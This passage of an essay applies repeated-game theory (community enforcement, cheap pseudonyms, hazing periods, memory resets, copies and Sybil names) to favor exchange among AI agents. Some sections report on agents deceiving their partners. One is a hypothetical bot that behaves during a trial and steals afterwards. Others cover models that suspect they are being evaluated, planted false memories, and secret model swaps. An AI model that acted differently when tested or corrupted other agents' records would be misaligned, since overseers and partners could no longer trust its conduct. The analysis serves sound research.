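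*Seeking Relationship Support* (Miller and Tan, 2018, work in progress) replaces ostracism with restitution. After X cheats Y, X has to move first whenever the two meet and work hard enough to give Y as much as it would have received without the offense. Y immediately compensates X for this effort, which makes X willing to do it but gives X no further gain. Z treats X the same way once it hears of the offense. Y and Z lose nothing in their future dealings with X, so they have no new reason to cheat each other, and the damage does not spread beyond X's own partners.

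This works on any network for links that have a common partner. Players need to know only who their own partners are and what happens among their partners and their partners' partners. But the model lets players vary how much effort they put in, which suits processor time better than access to a tool. It also assumes players can hide evidence but not forge it.

If agents can make false reports, they can use the threat of community punishment to extort their partners. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) studies an agent that does no work and then demands payment by threatening to report that the other side cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation completely. One remedy the paper identifies is investigating how much work the agent did.

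### Members and outsiders

In Çelebi's model, a community is a group whose members can credibly share information about how they treat one another. This information doesn't cover dealings with outsiders, which still depend on bilateral enforcement. By Proposition 8, a player with more than B* partners in a stable network belongs to a community of more than B* members and has no partners outside it. Members of smaller communities have at most B* partners, the same limit as without a community.

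The values in Çelebi's first example, where B* is 9, show why. In a community of 21 members who are all linked, a member that refuses another a favor loses all 20 partners. Their favors are worth about 89 to it in present value, so it does not refuse to save 1. But an outsider with nine partners would add only 0.0008 per period to what the member receives, because one of the other 20 can almost always help. The member would lose 0.0154 per period by doing favors for the outsider, so it will not keep such a partner however patient it is.

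For the same reason, each member would also like to drop a few partners inside the community, so the arrangement holds only if the other members treat quietly dropping a partner as an offense, just like refusing a request.

In Proposition 9, monitoring costs each member κ per period for each fellow member. The best size for a community falls as κ rises, and above some threshold the players do better with bilateral enforcement. In the example, this threshold is about 0.0037, or 1/270 of the cost of a favor. With κ at 0.002, the best community has 18 members. The threshold is so low because nine partners already meet 92% of a player's requests, so a larger community can add little.

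Çelebi developed these results to explain how medieval traders organized themselves, but they also imply a prediction about AI agents. Suppose a platform keeps a shared record of how its members treat each other. Software can read such a record easily, so κ should be low and the community large. Members that use it to keep more than B* partners will then drop the interchangeable partners they had outside the platform. An agent that stays outside would lose help it used to get, even if it had never refused anyone. It could still exchange favors with other outsiders, up to the cooperation bound.

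Outsiders with something unique to offer should be safe, since Çelebi's result does not hold for monopolistic favors. The platform could protect other outsiders by recording how members treat them, because a member that refused an outsider would then risk its other relationships.

The value of a shared record depends on what agents can achieve without it. When each partner is available 90% of the time, two partners meet 99% of an agent's requests, so a community can raise that by at most one percentage point. But a shared record can make some cooperation possible for agents too impatient to cooperate in pairs, like X, Y and Z.

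### Agents that always refuse

All of this assumes that every player responds to incentives. A large population of software agents will probably include some that never help anyone, because of a bug or because their operators set them up that way, and one such agent is enough to set off contagion. Ellison warned that in a large population the assumption that everyone is rational may be both important and implausible.

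No cleverer strategy solves this problem among strangers. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that if some players in a large, anonymous group always defect, and nobody can predict their number with any precision, the rest will almost always defect too. This is true for any discount factor, so more patience does not help.

The argument starts with a rational player who imitates the players that always defect. If there are 100 of them, the others see what they would see if there were 101 and every rational player followed the equilibrium. When 100 and 101 are about equally likely, one more apparent defector can have little effect on how the others behave on average. The imitator therefore keeps what it would have given up by cooperating and escapes almost all punishment. In an equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies, so the rational player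 must already have been defecting nearly all the time.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula gives an upper limit on how often rational players cooperate. Suppose that in each period two random strangers can each do the other a favor, with v = 7 and c = 1, and that each agent independently has a 1% chance of always refusing. With 10,000 agents, the rational ones can cooperate at most 36% of the time. With a million agents, the limit is 3.6%.

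The expected number of defectors matters more than their share of the population. If the players expect only one, the formula does not rule out cooperation in this example. The theorem also does not apply if the players know something precise about the number, such as that it is even, because they could then notice one additional defector.

Recognizing partners helps if the same partners meet often, because each pair can then enforce cooperation bilaterally. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show that recognition isn't enough when players interact constantly but rarely meet the same partner twice. Average payoffs then fall to those of mutual defection as (1 − δ)N grows without limit, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of players. A player learns one bit per meeting, which is whether the partner cooperated. Keeping track of N players therefore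 takes a number of meetings proportional to N, and by then punishment comes too late to deter defection.

Players can restore cooperation by talking to each other. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simpler scheme, each player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated a rational player. Partners compare blacklists before they act, and each refuses to cooperate with anyone on its own list. News about every individual then spreads exponentially fast, and cooperation is possible if (1 − δ) log N approaches zero. With δ = 0.99 and 10,000 players, that quantity is about 0.09, while (1 − δ)N is 100.

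Blacklists alone form only an approximate equilibrium, because they break down in the unlikely event that a large part of the population is bad. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct an exact equilibrium in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are rational. This requires messages long enough to describe a fixed share of the population individually. People would find this tedious, but a blacklist with one bit for each of a million agents takes only 125 kilobytes.

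Even known identities are not enough to sustain favors that benefit everyone at once. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) proves that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in large populations if some players never contribute, even when the others can pay individual contributors. This problem would affect agents that publish data for anyone to use, but not agents that grant access to one partner at a time.

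### What the record has to show

A central record can replace conversation, but a simple count of refusals may not work. Suppose a known cheater asks an agent for help. Refusing saves the agent c and adds a mark to its record, just as refusing an honest partner would. An agent that helps honest partners only to protect its record therefore has just as much reason to help the cheater, so nobody punishes the cheater.

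Formal results support this. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) models a large population that includes a few players with fixed behavior. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, constant defection is the only outcome that survives the paper's equilibrium test, however many of a partner's past actions a player can see. When two agents can do each other a favor at the same time, each saves c by refusing, whether or not the other helps, so the two gains are equal and the game is exactly on the borderline of this condition.

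Wolitzky describes two remedies. The first is for the record to show what both the player and the partner did in each past encounter, so that others can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate even in an infinite population, and the result still holds with small amounts of noise. The second is to give players a separate option to decline to deal with someone. Declining an honest partner means giving up a useful exchange, so nobody is tempted to misuse the option, and the record doesn't need to show what the partner did.

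More detailed records can also undermine cooperation. Wolitzky reports a result by Bhaskar and Thomas about lenders who see everything a borrower did in the last T periods. A borrower whose only default is exactly T periods old will have a clean record next period, so lenders have no reason to turn that borrower away. In effect, the record covers only T − 1 periods. The same argument then applies to T − 1, and so on until cooperation unravels. Cooperation returns if lenders see only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T periods, because they can't tell an old default from a recent one.

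Cooperation also depends on who decides what goes into the record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models players who choose which signals about their past actions to disclose. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who expect to stay in the community long enough almost always defect, so a longer expected stay can reduce cooperation. An agent platform would therefore do better to write the record itself than to rely on references that each agent selects.

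## Cheating a partner and starting again under a new name

Under a trigger strategy, an agent that cheats loses its partner. This threat doesn't deter an agent that can find another partner the next day who knows nothing about what happened. Suppose the agent with idle processors refuses to help the data agent, drops it, and starts exchanging favors with a stranger who has a similar feed and helps from the beginning. It has avoided doing one favor, lost nothing, and can then do the same to the stranger.

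An agent can also cheat its partners and then return to them under a new name, which is an identity reset. Even if the platform keeps a perfect record of every name, the agent will then appear to be a newcomer with no history.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves that no choice of punishment stops players from cheating a partner and starting again if everyone cooperates with new partners from the first round. In the model, players meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma for as long as both want to stay, and learn nothing about a new partner's past. A player who defects in the first round and then leaves would get the highest payoff in the game every time, so universal cooperation from the first round is never an equilibrium. To sustain cooperation, players must lose something when they start again with a new partner.

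### The price of free names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much a community loses when its members can cheat and return under new names. Everyone in the community can look up the full record of every name. In each period, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. After each period, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

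If names are permanent, players can follow a rule of cooperating with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous period, and the only losses come from mistakes. A player who can easily change names can defect today and return tomorrow as a newcomer. Threatening to stop all cooperation after a single defection would be as fragile as contagion, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

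Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" convention survives mistakes. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to deter cheating. A veteran who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of returning next period as a newcomer. Paying dues then lowers its payoff by 2 if it meets a veteran and by 1 if it meets another newcomer, whom it could have exploited under its old name. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), which equals the gain of 1.

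If a share s of players leaves each period, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − s/(2 − s), which is about 0.947 when s is 0.1. Honest newcomers bear this loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large enough for mistakes to be common, no equilibrium does much better than one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Veterans must expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers, or they would cheat and return under a new name. Exploiting newcomers creates this difference with the smallest total loss, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. If both defected, the pair would lose 2 in total rather than 1.

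A platform could instead treat newcomers well and charge a fee for each name. But a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a tenth of the players leave each period, and money matters only a hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor. The fee must exceed 100 to deter a rich player from gaining 1 by cheating, while a poor player's entire stay is worth 10 on average. Returning the fees to players would help, but it would reward them for staying after they had lost interest, and those who expected to leave early would still lose money.

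### Names that each person can get only once

Friedman and Resnick's own remedy is for an intermediary to issue each person just one name per community. Players may still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those who do, so in equilibrium all players use the issued names. They then always cooperate, except by mistake, and newcomers face no penalty for being new.

The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper. A player writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their true signature. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a name before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the player then takes out and shows others. A cryptographic method called a blind signature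 does the same with encryption keys.

The intermediary could still guess who is behind a name that appears right after a request, so players should wait a random time before using a new name. People could also obtain extra names by borrowing other people's identities. Somebody also has to decide how large a community each name covers. A name that covers every marketplace gives a cheater more to lose, but it also lets others link activities that a person wants to keep separate.

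For AI agents, the scheme would have to issue names to operators rather than programs, because it depends on a true identity that is hard to duplicate.

### A costly opening with every new partner

Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study the case with no records at all. They mention AI agents such as trading bots as players that might conceal their identity more easily than people. Two players choose among three actions, and each cell shows the row player's payoff first:

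| | D | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| C1 | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| C2 | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

D is the best choice in a single round whatever the other player does. If the two players could never leave each other, a trigger strategy would let them play C2 from the start at any discount factor of at least 0.6. If a player can cheat and then leave, it gets 14 from each new partner.

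In Berker and Conitzer's solution, everyone follows the same plan with each new partner and leaves if the partner deviates from it. Harsher punishments would add nothing, because the partner could escape them by leaving.

Suppose the plan is D, C1, and then C2 forever, which gives a player 4, 5, 8, 8 and so on. A player who cheats during the C2 phase gains 14 − 8 = 6 once, but then loses (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7 by repeating the opening with a new partner, so a very patient player does not cheat. For such a player, cheating at C1 every time is also worse than cooperating, since it gives 4 and 11 in turn, an average of 7.5 instead of 8. Both forms of cheating become unprofitable at the same discount factor, about 0.897, so the freedom to leave makes cooperation considerably harder even with the best plan.

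The opening rounds are a hazing period, which can be too short or longer than necessary. If players skip D and begin with C1, a cheat can collect 11 in every round. If they go from D straight to C2, a cheat alternates between 4 and 14, an average of 9. Playing D, C1, C1, C2 and so on is stable, but the additional round of C1 lowers each player's payoff by 3 and deters no more cheating than the shorter plan, D, C1, C2 and so on.

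For very patient players, a plan that ends in the best mutual payoff p_max is stable if and only if, for every round k,

Σ (p_max − pᵢ) > p*ₖ − p_max,

where the sum runs over the rounds i before k. Here pᵢ is the payoff from following the plan in round i, and p*ₖ is the most a player can get by deviating in round k. The left side is what a player would lose by repeating the opening, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. In the example, players can use C1 only once the earlier rounds have cost more than 3, and C2 only once they have cost more than 6. The payoffs are whole numbers, so the opening must cost at least 7, which is exactly what D followed by C1 costs.

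Berker and Conitzer prove that every optimal plan begins with a finite hazing period, after which every round gives the same payoff, the highest in the plan. If players are patient enough, that payoff is the best one they can get by choosing the same action. Payoffs need not rise steadily during hazing, because a round with a lower payoff may be safe from cheating only after a round with a higher one.

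Finding the opening that gives up the least total payoff is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. The losses from the opening rounds have to add up to just more than the temptation, and with large, awkward payoffs there may be many combinations to try. When payoffs are whole numbers of ordinary size, this is hardly an obstacle, because one of Berker and Conitzer's algorithms takes time proportional to the number of actions times the temptation. Another algorithm comes as close to the optimum as the user wants in polynomial time. A platform with a few dozen levels of service could calculate its hazing period easily.

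### Partners in unequal positions

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) allows the two players to have different payoffs and follow different plans. The players can then do better by taking turns than by both choosing the same action. In one of the paper's games, each player gets 8 per round from the best identical actions, but averages 8.5 by alternating between 17 and 0.

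Sometimes the hazing that sacrifices the least payoff is unfair to one player. Fleischmann and colleagues describe a game in which cooperation gives each player 99, and the opening that sacrifices the least is a single round that gives one player 5 and the other 50. Finding such an opening is again NP-hard in general, but they give a practical algorithm for plans that end in the highest possible total payoff.

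Patient players can reach a long-run arrangement if, for some pair of actions, each player's best deviation gives it less than the arrangement will give it on average. New partners repeat those actions for long enough, then begin the arrangement. In favor exchange, mutual refusal is such a pair, since neither agent can get more than 0 by deviating from it. After a long enough opening of refusals, agents can therefore reach even a lopsided deal in which one grants every request and the other grants one in five. This assumes that agents keep their roles when they change partners. If roles were assigned at random each time, a patient agent in the worse role would keep leaving until it got the better one.

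Players in this model may also leave when nobody has cheated. In one example, two players take turns receiving a payoff of 1, and whoever receives it first can leave right afterwards and collect another 1 from the next partner. An agent that owes favors under a chip or debt scheme could likewise abandon its debt by starting again with someone else, so those schemes would need a hazing period too.

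### Why new partners might skip the opening

Economists had studied relationships that start with low payoffs well before these papers. *Building Trust* (Datta, 1996) models lending to borrowers who can run away with the money, and finds that trust grows slowly even though nobody has private information about their own character. *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (Kranton, 1996) describes the low payoffs at the start of a relationship as a "bond".

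Kranton also points out that two new partners are tempted to skip the bond as long as everyone else insists on it. They can cooperate at once, because either of them would still face a bond elsewhere after cheating. In Berker and Conitzer's example, each would gain 7 by skipping it. But if every pair skipped the bond, a cheater could start again without losing anything, and cheating would be worthwhile.

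Kranton finds that the temptation disappears if new partners are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future, because rushing into full cooperation is then risky. Players also differ in this way in Ghosh and Ray's 1996 model. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara point out that the slow start in that model separates the types of player, while the one in Datta's model only discourages players from leaving.

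In their own model, not everyone has to go through hazing. In one numerical example, a population in which everyone defects for one round before cooperating earns about 50 per period, out of a possible 55. A stable mixture in which nearly 90% cooperate immediately and the rest defect in the first round earns about 54. The risk of meeting one of these defectors is enough to keep the others from leaving good partners.

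Information from former partners can also shorten the opening phase of a new partnership. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* finds that a letter shortens it even when nobody can verify the letter's content.

### Whether a population would learn to do this

An equilibrium is of little use if agents never reach it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a large population in which each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, repeating the last move forever, and successful sequences spread by imitation. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

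With these payoffs, every stable cooperative sequence starts with at least two defections. When sequences have seven moves and players are very patient, 17 sequences are stable. One is constant defection, and the other 16 end in cooperation. As longer sequences are allowed and players become more patient, the share of starting populations that end in constant defection shrinks to zero.

Populations tend to settle on more hazing than they need. Russell and colleagues ran simulations from 100,000 random starting points and found that more of them led to sequences with longer hazing periods. The best sequence, which defects twice and then cooperates forever, becomes less likely as the permitted sequence length grows, because there are more sequences that defect against it later.

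Communication might instead shorten the opening. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider players who recognize each other by a new signal and agree on a shorter opening. If such a group must be able to sustain cooperation by itself, only the shortest opening that still deters cheating is safe from being replaced. Agents whose operators publish a common protocol might therefore do better than agents that start with random strategies and copy each other.

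Partnerships can also end by accident. In their example, Russell and colleagues calculate that a cooperative sequence can be stable only if the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below one half. Even then, they can no longer guarantee that constant defection dies out as sequences grow longer.

### More interchangeable partners, higher entry costs

None of these models covers an agent with several partners who can do the same favor. But combining them with Çelebi's payoffs suggests that interchangeable partners make entry costs more important. This is an inference that nobody has yet proved in a single model.

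Suppose an agent can replace a partner immediately, but each new partnership opens with a number of periods in which neither side does favors. As before, v = 7, c = 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent with one partner loses 0.225 for each period without favors, so an opening of five periods is enough to deter it from refusing a request. If every agent has five partners, an agent that replaces one loses only 0.060 per period, because the other four can usually help, so the opening has to last 19 periods. With nine partners each, the loss is 0.011 per period and the opening has to last 265 periods.

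With ten partners, no hazing period is long enough, because an agent would refuse to do a favor even if it lost the tenth partner forever. A hazing period can therefore make cooperation possible with up to nine partners, which is Çelebi's bound, but it cannot raise that bound.

Difficulty in finding a new partner would deter cheating, as hazing does. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that if players are likely enough to spend time without a partner, they can cooperate from the first round. An agent that depends on the only supplier of a data feed faces this difficulty, since after cheating it could only try to return under a new name. An agent that needs processor time can get it from almost anyone, so its search is short and the entry cost has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

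An entry payment would avoid the long wait. It would have to be about 1.01, whether an agent has one partner or nine. But an honest agent whose ninth partner shuts down would also have to pay it to find a replacement, which would be worth only about 1.09 to that agent.

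## Agents that can be copied, wiped or replaced

A cheater that returns under a new name leaves its record behind. An operator can also keep an agent's name but erase its memory, run many copies of it at once, replace its language model or sell its account. Each of these operations undermines a different assumption of the folk theorem.

### Who the player is

With an AI agent, an instance, a name and an operator share the player's role. The instance, one running copy of the program, decides whether to grant a request. Partners attach memories of past dealings to the name. The operator pays for the processor time and goes without favors when partners stop helping.

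A name does not identify one particular program either. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model (the trained weights) from the agent, which is a model with particular instructions, a persona and access to tools. The same agent may run as thousands of instances at once. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain by its identifier, cryptographic keys, capabilities, model and degree of autonomy. An operator could change the model without changing the identifier.

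Suppose each player is a single instance. Many instances run for one task and then end. If such an instance cared only about its own future, its discount factor would be 0 and it would refuse to do any favors. It could still have a reason to cooperate if it cared about later instances that run under the same name.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested how models treat other instances on a simulated platform where each model had to pay 10 credits a round to keep running. Two prompts described the other model as having the same weights and context, but one called it a "continuation" and the other a "fork". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was very willing to let its own instance shut down if its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued the credits of nearly every other model as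 highly as its own, related or not. Perrault and Wilder warn that the framing of a task can change such behavior dramatically. A partner therefore can't count on an instance to protect the reputation of the name it runs under.

The operator is a better target for the threat of being cut off. If the data agent cuts off a name after a refusal, the operator loses the future favors that name would have received. Ending the instance that refused would barely affect the operator, which can start another in seconds. The threat works if the operator expects to keep using the name and controls how its agents respond to requests. It works less well when the model's developer changes the agent's behavior in an update, because partners then punish the operator for a change it didn't choose.

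Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents. They list eight conditions it requires, including a lasting identity, memory and sensitivity to punishment, and trace all eight to a body that persists and can suffer. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it may write apologetically about a punishment but lose the lesson when its context resets.

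This is a good argument against treating the instance as the player, but it doesn't settle whether the operator can be the player. A trigger strategy only requires that whoever makes the decisions expects to lose by cheating. Firms have no bodies either, but they protect their reputations as staff come and go because their owners would lose money if they didn't. Hu and colleagues expect punishing operators to fail too, because the link between an agent and a responsible principal erodes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists owners who deny responsibility for their agents among the main threats. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can tie agents' names to operators.

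### Wiping an agent's memory

Wiping an agent's memory breaks the assumption that players remember past exchanges, but the threat of punishment depends only on the memory of the partner that was refused. If an agent that refused a favor forgets doing so, its partner can still shun it.

Suppose that in each period a reset ends the relationship with probability r, and that the two agents never reunite or find new partners. Each agent then discounts the next period's favors by δ(1 − r) instead of δ, because the relationship may not survive until then. Cooperation in the two-player example needed a discount factor of at least 0.816, so with δ = 0.99, the agents will not help even a single partner if r is above about 17.5%.

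The limit is the same if a reset leaves the relationship intact but makes the refused agent forget the refusal and start helping again. The refuser then loses the partner's favors only until the next reset, so the sum is the same.

An agent with several interchangeable partners can tolerate far fewer resets, because it loses less when any one of them stops helping. The table replaces δ with δ(1 − r) in Çelebi's condition for the first example, assuming that resets happen at random and erase only a partner's memory of refusals. Çelebi does not consider resets, so these figures and the 17.5% are calculations from the model, not published results.

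| Chance of a reset per period (r) | Effective discount factor | Most partners an agent can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 7 |
| 5% | 0.941 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.842 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.792 | 0 |

An agent that starts every session with an empty memory has an r close to 1, so partners have no reason to fear refusing it. If its operator keeps a log and loads it into each new instance, the agent recognizes every partner that ever refused it, and r is effectively 0 however often the operator wipes the program. The operator has a good reason to keep the log because it deters partners from refusing.

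Sometimes an operator has to delete information. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People might give it their medical history only if it deletes the records of everyone it finds unsuitable. A log for favor exchange needs much less information, because it only has to record which partners refused.

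Logs also have weaknesses. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can edit an agent's external memory without the agent noticing. They also cite an attack in which outsiders planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. A cheater could use such an attack to remove the record of a refusal or invent a favor it is owed. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes that many agents pool their observations in a record outside any single agent, so that wiping one agent does not erase what the others saw.

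An agent that owes a favor might also claim to have forgotten it. Under the chip and debt schemes described earlier, this gains the agent little if the creditor has kept its own log, because the creditor can refuse further favors until the agent repays the one it owes.

### When forgetting makes an agent more trustworthy

A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it has seen or done. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which more memory leaves every player worse off.

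Alice is considering an investment bot called Bobble, which comes with a free trial. If Bobble misbehaves during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets access to her money, which it can invest for the benefit of both or steal. If Bobble has perfect recall, it behaves during the trial and steals afterwards. Alice foresees this and turns Bobble down.

Now suppose Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over. It has to follow the same rule during the trial and after it, and if it sometimes steals, it may get caught during the trial. It therefore doesn't steal in either case, and Alice can trust it.

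Some invented payoffs show when this works. Let Bobble earn 8 by investing honestly, 12 by stealing, and 0 if it misbehaves in the trial. If it misbehaves with probability x each time it acts, it earns on average

(1 − x)[12x + 8(1 − x)] = 8 − 4x − 4x²,

which is highest at x = 0. If it could earn 20 by stealing, the average would be 8 + 4x − 12x², and Bobble would do best to misbehave one time in six. With payoffs of this form, forgetting keeps Bobble honest only if stealing pays at most twice as much as investing.

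Berker and colleagues prove that perfect recall can harm both players by an arbitrarily large amount. Memory can't hurt a player who acts alone and plays optimally, because such a player can ignore what it remembers. In Alice's case the harm comes from what she expects a bot with a good memory to do.

The example covers a single deal with one trial, so there is no later relationship to lose. It also requires that Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real thing and that Alice knows this. Tests often fail this requirement. Tewolde and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emission tests. Language models can also suspect a test. Z.ai's GLM 5.3, the third model in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, raised the possibility of an evaluation or simulation in 19% of sampled answers even when the prompt did not mention one.

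An agent this forgetful also could not follow a hazing plan, because it would not know whether the costly opening was over. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, a player must choose left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half, but forgets everything after each round. It can do no better than choose at random, so over four rounds it succeeds one time in 16. Favor exchange benefits from agents that remember who refused them but cannot tell when cheating has become safe.

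### Running many copies

An operator with enough processors can start more copies of its agent and have them help each other. This raises the operator's minimax value, because outside partners can no longer hold its payoff to 0 by refusing every favor.

In Çelebi's first example, a few copies are enough to replace an outside partner. Suppose an operator loses nothing when its copies help its agent, and each copy is able to help a quarter of the time, independently of the others. An outside agent with no other partners offers to exchange favors. With five copies, the relationship is worth 2.45 to the operator in present value, after subtracting the favors it will have to do later. With six, it is worth only 0.91, less than the 1 the operator would lose by granting today's request. The operator would refuse the request, so the relationship is not worth starting. This too is a calculation from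 Çelebi's formulas, which do not include copies.

The number of copies needed to replace an outsider depends on the assumptions. If a copy has to delay a job of its own to help, and the operator loses 1 as a result, the operator needs seven copies. An outsider with eight other partners asks for help less often, so the operator needs nine free copies to replace it. But if every agent is available 90% of the time, one free copy can replace an outsider with no other partners.

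The calculation probably overstates how well copies can replace partners, because copies of the same agent tend to have the same gaps. If all six copies ran short of processors at the same times, they would be no more useful than one, and the outsider would be worth 15.8 instead of 0.91. If the outsider had a data feed that none of the copies could reach, it would be worth 22.3, the same as if there were no copies. An operator with many copies should therefore look for partners with different data, tools or suppliers.

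Partners with different names may still be similar. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents which found that most of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. An operator that uses agents from three companies to protect itself against failures may find that all three fail on the same task.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats copies that cannot share what they know as a single player who forgets. Games with such a player may have no Nash equilibrium in which the player randomizes separately at each decision. In the paper's example, a soccer player taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle and again at the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If the shooter favors one side, the goalkeeper covers it. If the shooter tosses a coin each time, the choices often differ, and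 the shooter would do better by always picking the same side. The goalkeeper would then cover that side, so no pair of strategies is stable.

An equilibrium exists if the shooter can toss one coin and use the result for both choices. Copies could do the same by sharing a random number in advance. Without this or a similar link, an operator's copies may not behave like the single player that the folk theorem assumes.

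### Many copies under one name

Copies can also make enforcement stronger. Suppose two operators each run six copies, and each copy exchanges a different kind of favor with one copy on the other side. If every copy has its own name and no one knows who runs it, each pair needs a discount factor of at least 0.816 to sustain the exchange. If each operator uses one visible name for all six, a refusal by one copy can end all six relationships, and the threshold falls to about 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.8, for example, the operator would gain 1 by refusing but lose future favors worth 5.4, so it grants the request.

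The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied the same mechanism in 1990 among firms that compete in several markets. As with punishment by third parties, they found that it does not help identical firms collude in identical markets but can help when the firms or markets differ. The threshold of 0.43 also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If all six came on the same day, the operator could save 6 by refusing them all, more than the 5.4 it would lose.

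A shared name also makes mistakes more damaging. If each of six copies wrongly refuses a request in 1% of periods, independently of the others, a strict partner will end all six relationships after about 17 periods on average. With separate names, each relationship would last about 100 periods on average. A flaw in the underlying model is worse because it can make all the copies fail in the same period, leaving none to stand in for the others.

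### One operator behind many names

An operator may instead want its copies to look unrelated, so it gives them separate names. Computer scientists call these *Sybil identities*. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that when identities are easy to create, the same economic entity may be able to run several agents at once. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a malicious participant can use many names to gain influence or avoid punishment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of this kind in agent registries on three blockchains.

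Sybil identities, where one operator uses several names, can defeat even bilateral enforcement. In Çelebi's model, players know how many partners each of their partners has, which tells them whether to expect help. In the first example, an agent can keep at most nine partners. Suppose one operator uses two names, each with nine partners, and can ask for favors under either. With 18 partners, any one partner's favors add only about 0.002 per period to what the operator receives, while doing favors for that partner loses it about 0.015, so it will refuse when asked. Each partner still expects cooperation because it sees a name with only nine links.

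Hidden copies also distort shared records, because an operator can have its own agents praise each other. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation function can be symmetric, Sybil-proof and nontrivial at the same time. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which names gave them. An operator could therefore copy the entire community, including its ratings, and the function would score the copy the same as the original.

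This theorem does not cover agents that put their own experience first, because they do not treat all names alike. Such an agent can rely on a partner that has helped it 50 times, even if a thousand false names recommend another agent. But it then learns little about strangers, so it loses most of the benefit of a shared record.

### Swapping the model behind a name

The folk theorem also assumes that the players and their payoffs stay the same, and its basic version assumes that everyone sees what the others do. An operator can break both assumptions by replacing an agent's model while keeping its name.

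Ramil and colleagues describe an operator that registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. The model can also change through routine updates, which Hu and colleagues note that providers regularly make without notice. They contrast agents with aircraft, whose registration numbers work well because modifications leave physical traces and require new certification.

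A swap matters less if partners use the record only to decide whom to punish, because the same operator still wants the same future favors and has the same reasons to cooperate. But partners also use the record to estimate what they will get. Suppose an operator switches to a cheaper model, which reduces what it gives up per favor from 1 to 0.2 and what its partner gains from 7 to 3. The partner still gives up 1 for each favor it returns, so it now needs a discount factor of at least 0.930 to stay, up from 0.816. If it doesn't notice the change, it may keep helping on terms it would have rejected.

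Partners can test which model they are dealing with, but a seller that recognizes the test can evade it, as with the relay audits described earlier. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behavior over time with a fingerprint of the model its operator declared. This could reveal a secret swap, but a partner would still have to decide whether the operator meant to cheat or had installed a bad update.

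### Selling a name

An operator can also sell an agent's name, along with its record and its relationships with partners. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed standard that could support such sales by representing agents as NFTs, unique blockchain tokens that one owner can transfer to another. After a sale, partners deal with a new player under a name they trust, and that player may differ in its patience and in how hard it finds favors to do.

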